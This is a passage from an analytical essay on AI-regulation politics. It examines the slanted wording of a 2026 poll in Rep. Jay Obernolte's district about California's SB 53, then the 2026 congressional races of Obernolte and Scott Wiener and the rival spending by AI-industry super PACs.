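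The apparent absence of polls on SB 53 also counts slightly against the argument. If the bill's co-sponsors had thought Newsom feared the majority, they could have reminded him of it with a new survey asking voters how they would react to another veto. But they may have considered this unnecessary or thought pressure would annoy a governor who was already leaning their way.

Hochul's decision weakens the argument a little more. She had not vetoed an earlier frontier AI bill, yet she signed a comparable law eight days after the Trump administration published an executive order against "onerous" state AI laws. So a governor could sign a bill like this one without fearing the political consequences of a second veto. Newsom may still have felt that pressure, but the milder text and weaker opposition are enough to explain his signature.

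### A poll in Jay Obernolte's district

After SB 53 became law, some members of Congress wanted federal rules to override state AI laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led this effort in the House. They and four other members introduced the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act), according to Obernolte's office.

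Public Policy Polling surveyed Obernolte's district on 14 and 15 May 2026 for the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns for tighter control of large technology companies. The group published the results in *Obernolte’s Constituents Oppose Congressman’s Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) on 22 May, eleven days before the primary. It reported that 56 per cent of his constituents opposed his efforts to weaken California's laws on catastrophic risk, and that 43 per cent would be less likely to support a candidate who favoured weakening them.

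The questions in Public Policy Polling's *California CD 23 Survey Results* (2026) were as one-sided as the Chamber's in 2024. Respondents read that Obernolte's legislation would "weaken or water down" California's safeguards against the worst dangers of AI, such as mass deaths and biological and chemical weapons. The pollster then asked whether Congress should weaken these laws or keep them. Fifty-six per cent wanted to keep them, 16 per cent wanted to weaken them, and 29 per cent were not sure.

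The question presents the critics' view of the legislation as fact. Its sponsors would not say they aim to "weaken" protection against biological weapons, and respondents heard none of the reasons that Obernolte's side gives, such as sparing companies a patchwork of state rules. They also were not told that the federal bill would put anything in place of the state laws. The group's director, Sacha Haworth, acknowledged that it would. In The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026), she complained that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", meaning that states could no longer go further than Congress.

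The description of California's law was no better. The pollster did not name SB 53 or mention what it requires, mainly that developers publish their safety plans and report incidents. Someone who knew the law only from this question might have thought it banned AI systems that could help make weapons.

Bold Decision omitted the purpose of SB 1047 from its question, while Public Policy Polling described only the purpose of the California laws. Each wording made one answer sound reckless. Like the Chamber poll, the Public Policy Polling survey was a message test, not a push poll in the strict sense.

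Given that wording, 56 per cent is a modest result. Binder's question also mentioned biological weapons and left out any counter-argument, and it drew 77 per cent support. One reason for the difference is that 29 per cent of Obernolte's constituents were unsure. Among those who took a side, 78 per cent wanted to keep the laws. Party loyalty may be another reason, because the question named a Republican congressman, and 55 per cent of the sample had voted for Donald Trump in 2024 and 39 per cent for Kamala Harris. Forty-two per cent of respondents liked Obernolte and 29 per cent disliked him.

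The group's release also changed the meaning of some numbers by calling the respondents "likely voters" and "constituents", when the pollster had sampled people likely to vote in the June primary. Primary voters tend to be older and more partisan than the rest of the electorate, and 35 per cent of this sample were over 65. The ±3.3 margin is calculated for a simple random sample of 866 people, so it does not account for weighting.

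The change to the wording behind the 43 per cent figure was more serious. The group said that 43 per cent would be less likely to back a candidate who supported weakening "those California laws". The pollster had asked about a candidate who "voted to weaken potentially life-saving AI guardrails", without mentioning California or any specific law. For a question worded that way, 43 per cent is surprisingly low.

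AIPI had asked a similar question about state legislators and SB 1047 in July 2024.

| | AIPI, July 2024 | Public Policy Polling, May 2026 | Public Policy Polling, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the politician did | Supported SB 1047 | Voted to weaken "potentially life-saving AI guardrails" | Voted to weaken laws protecting children from harm by chatbots |
| Answer favouring regulation (%) | 38 more likely | 43 less likely | 53 less likely |
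| Answer against regulation (%) | 16 less likely | 9 more likely | 10 more likely |
| No difference (%) | 47 | 23 | 15 |
| Not sure (%) | – | 25 | 22 |

In both years, nearly half of respondents said that catastrophic-risk rules would not affect their vote or that they did not know. The later question used much stronger language and its sample was more Republican, so the similar results do not prove that the issue mattered as much to voters in both years. But they give no sign that catastrophic risk had become a voting issue in this district.

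The question about chatbots and children got a stronger response, raising the share of "less likely" answers by 10 points. It was just as loaded, with references to suicide, sexual exploitation, psychosis and addiction. The Tech Oversight Project reported a similar pattern in Trahan's district, where 58 per cent were less likely to support a candidate who would weaken catastrophic-risk laws and 66 per cent said the same about chatbot protections. This may be because people can picture a chatbot endangering a child more easily than a weapon that has not yet been built.

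The least reliable question was about data centres. Respondents first read that AI data centres had increased household utility bills in Southern California by as much as 52 per cent in five years. The question gave no source and did not allow for other causes of the increase. When then asked about speeding up permits by "bypassing input from local communities", 60 per cent were opposed. The catastrophic-risk question came earlier, so the claim about bills did not affect its result.

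No industry-funded poll has surfaced that asked these voters the industry's version of the question. The nearest equivalents are the questions about federal and state policy in the Chamber poll and the joint poll of 2024. Neither shows what Californians think of replacing SB 53 with a federal standard, because the Chamber poll did not describe such a standard and the joint poll asked what California should do if Congress did not act.

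The industry did spend money on the race. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. According to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*, the group backed Obernolte in the primary as part of a $750,000 programme for House races in California and Washington state.

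### AI law in the 2026 elections

Obernolte narrowly kept his seat in November 2026 against Tessa Lynn Hodge, a Democrat and social worker. The Los Angeles Times' *Republican Rep. Obernolte declared winner in tight Southern California congressional race* (2026) reported that the Associated Press called the race almost two weeks after election day, when he led by a few thousand votes. Democrats had redrawn the district to make it safely Republican, and 37 per cent of its registered voters were Republicans and 32 per cent were Democrats.

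Republicans did badly almost everywhere, which explains such a close result in a district meant to be safe more simply than a backlash against his work on AI would. The article mentions no such backlash. The Los Angeles Times' *California Democrats crush GOP opponents in first test of new district maps* (2026) described the largest national swing in the popular vote in a single election cycle since Watergate, and analysts attributed the Democrats' success in California to tariffs, petrol prices and immigration raids. David Valadao, a Central Valley Republican who had survived many hard races, lost his seat.

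That result could still include a small effect of AI. In the district poll, "less likely" answers exceeded "more likely" ones by 34 points on catastrophic risk. Suppose one voter in ten learned about Obernolte's position, and it changed the vote of one in ten of those who said it would. That would move 34 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.3 per cent of voters. In an electorate of 250,000, about 850 people would switch to Hodge, reducing Obernolte's lead by 1,700 votes. The assumptions are invented, but they show that an effect too small to notice in most districts could have come close to changing the outcome in this one. Only a survey of people who had voted there could detect it.

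Scott Wiener's election to Congress was more obviously connected with AI. He beat city supervisor Connie Chan for the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up. With about 57 per cent of the vote counted, he led by 55 per cent to 44, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*. Chan expected the gap to narrow considerably.

AI was an issue in the campaign. In September, *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI* (Pho, 2026) reported that canvassers were preparing for harder questions from voters after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly quit and accused AI firms of gambling with people's lives. But both candidates wanted to restrain the industry and disagreed about how. Wiener's victory was therefore not a referendum on SB 53, since a voter who cared only about having AI rules could have chosen either candidate.

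Wiener's election was not a verdict on Pelosi's opposition to SB 1047 either. She had endorsed Chan, citing Chan's record of public service, her background as an immigrant and the value of electing women. In the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026), Wiener's victory statement mentions AI in half a sentence, after housing, health care, clean energy and transport. He had campaigned mainly on his record as a legislator, on opposing Trump and on lowering the cost of living.

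Wiener's AI laws mattered to donors. Public First Action, a group with funding from Anthropic, reportedly put another $3 million toward supporting him in October, according to Zhou (2026), in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations from individual Anthropic employees by the end of March, worth more than $880,000 and spread across several campaigns, including Wiener's.

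In 2024 the campaign for SB 1047 had little to counter the industry's lobbyists and donors except majority support in polls and about 4,000 phone calls. By 2026 a politician who wrote an AI safety law could expect one part of the industry to spend millions supporting them and another to spend millions attacking them. The New Republic reported that in the congressional primary of Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, Leading the Future spent over $7 million against him and Public First Action's committee spent $10 million for him. Politicians who support such laws therefore no longer depend only on voters who approve of regulation but rarely act on that view. The new money also makes it harder to tell from an election result what those voters wanted.
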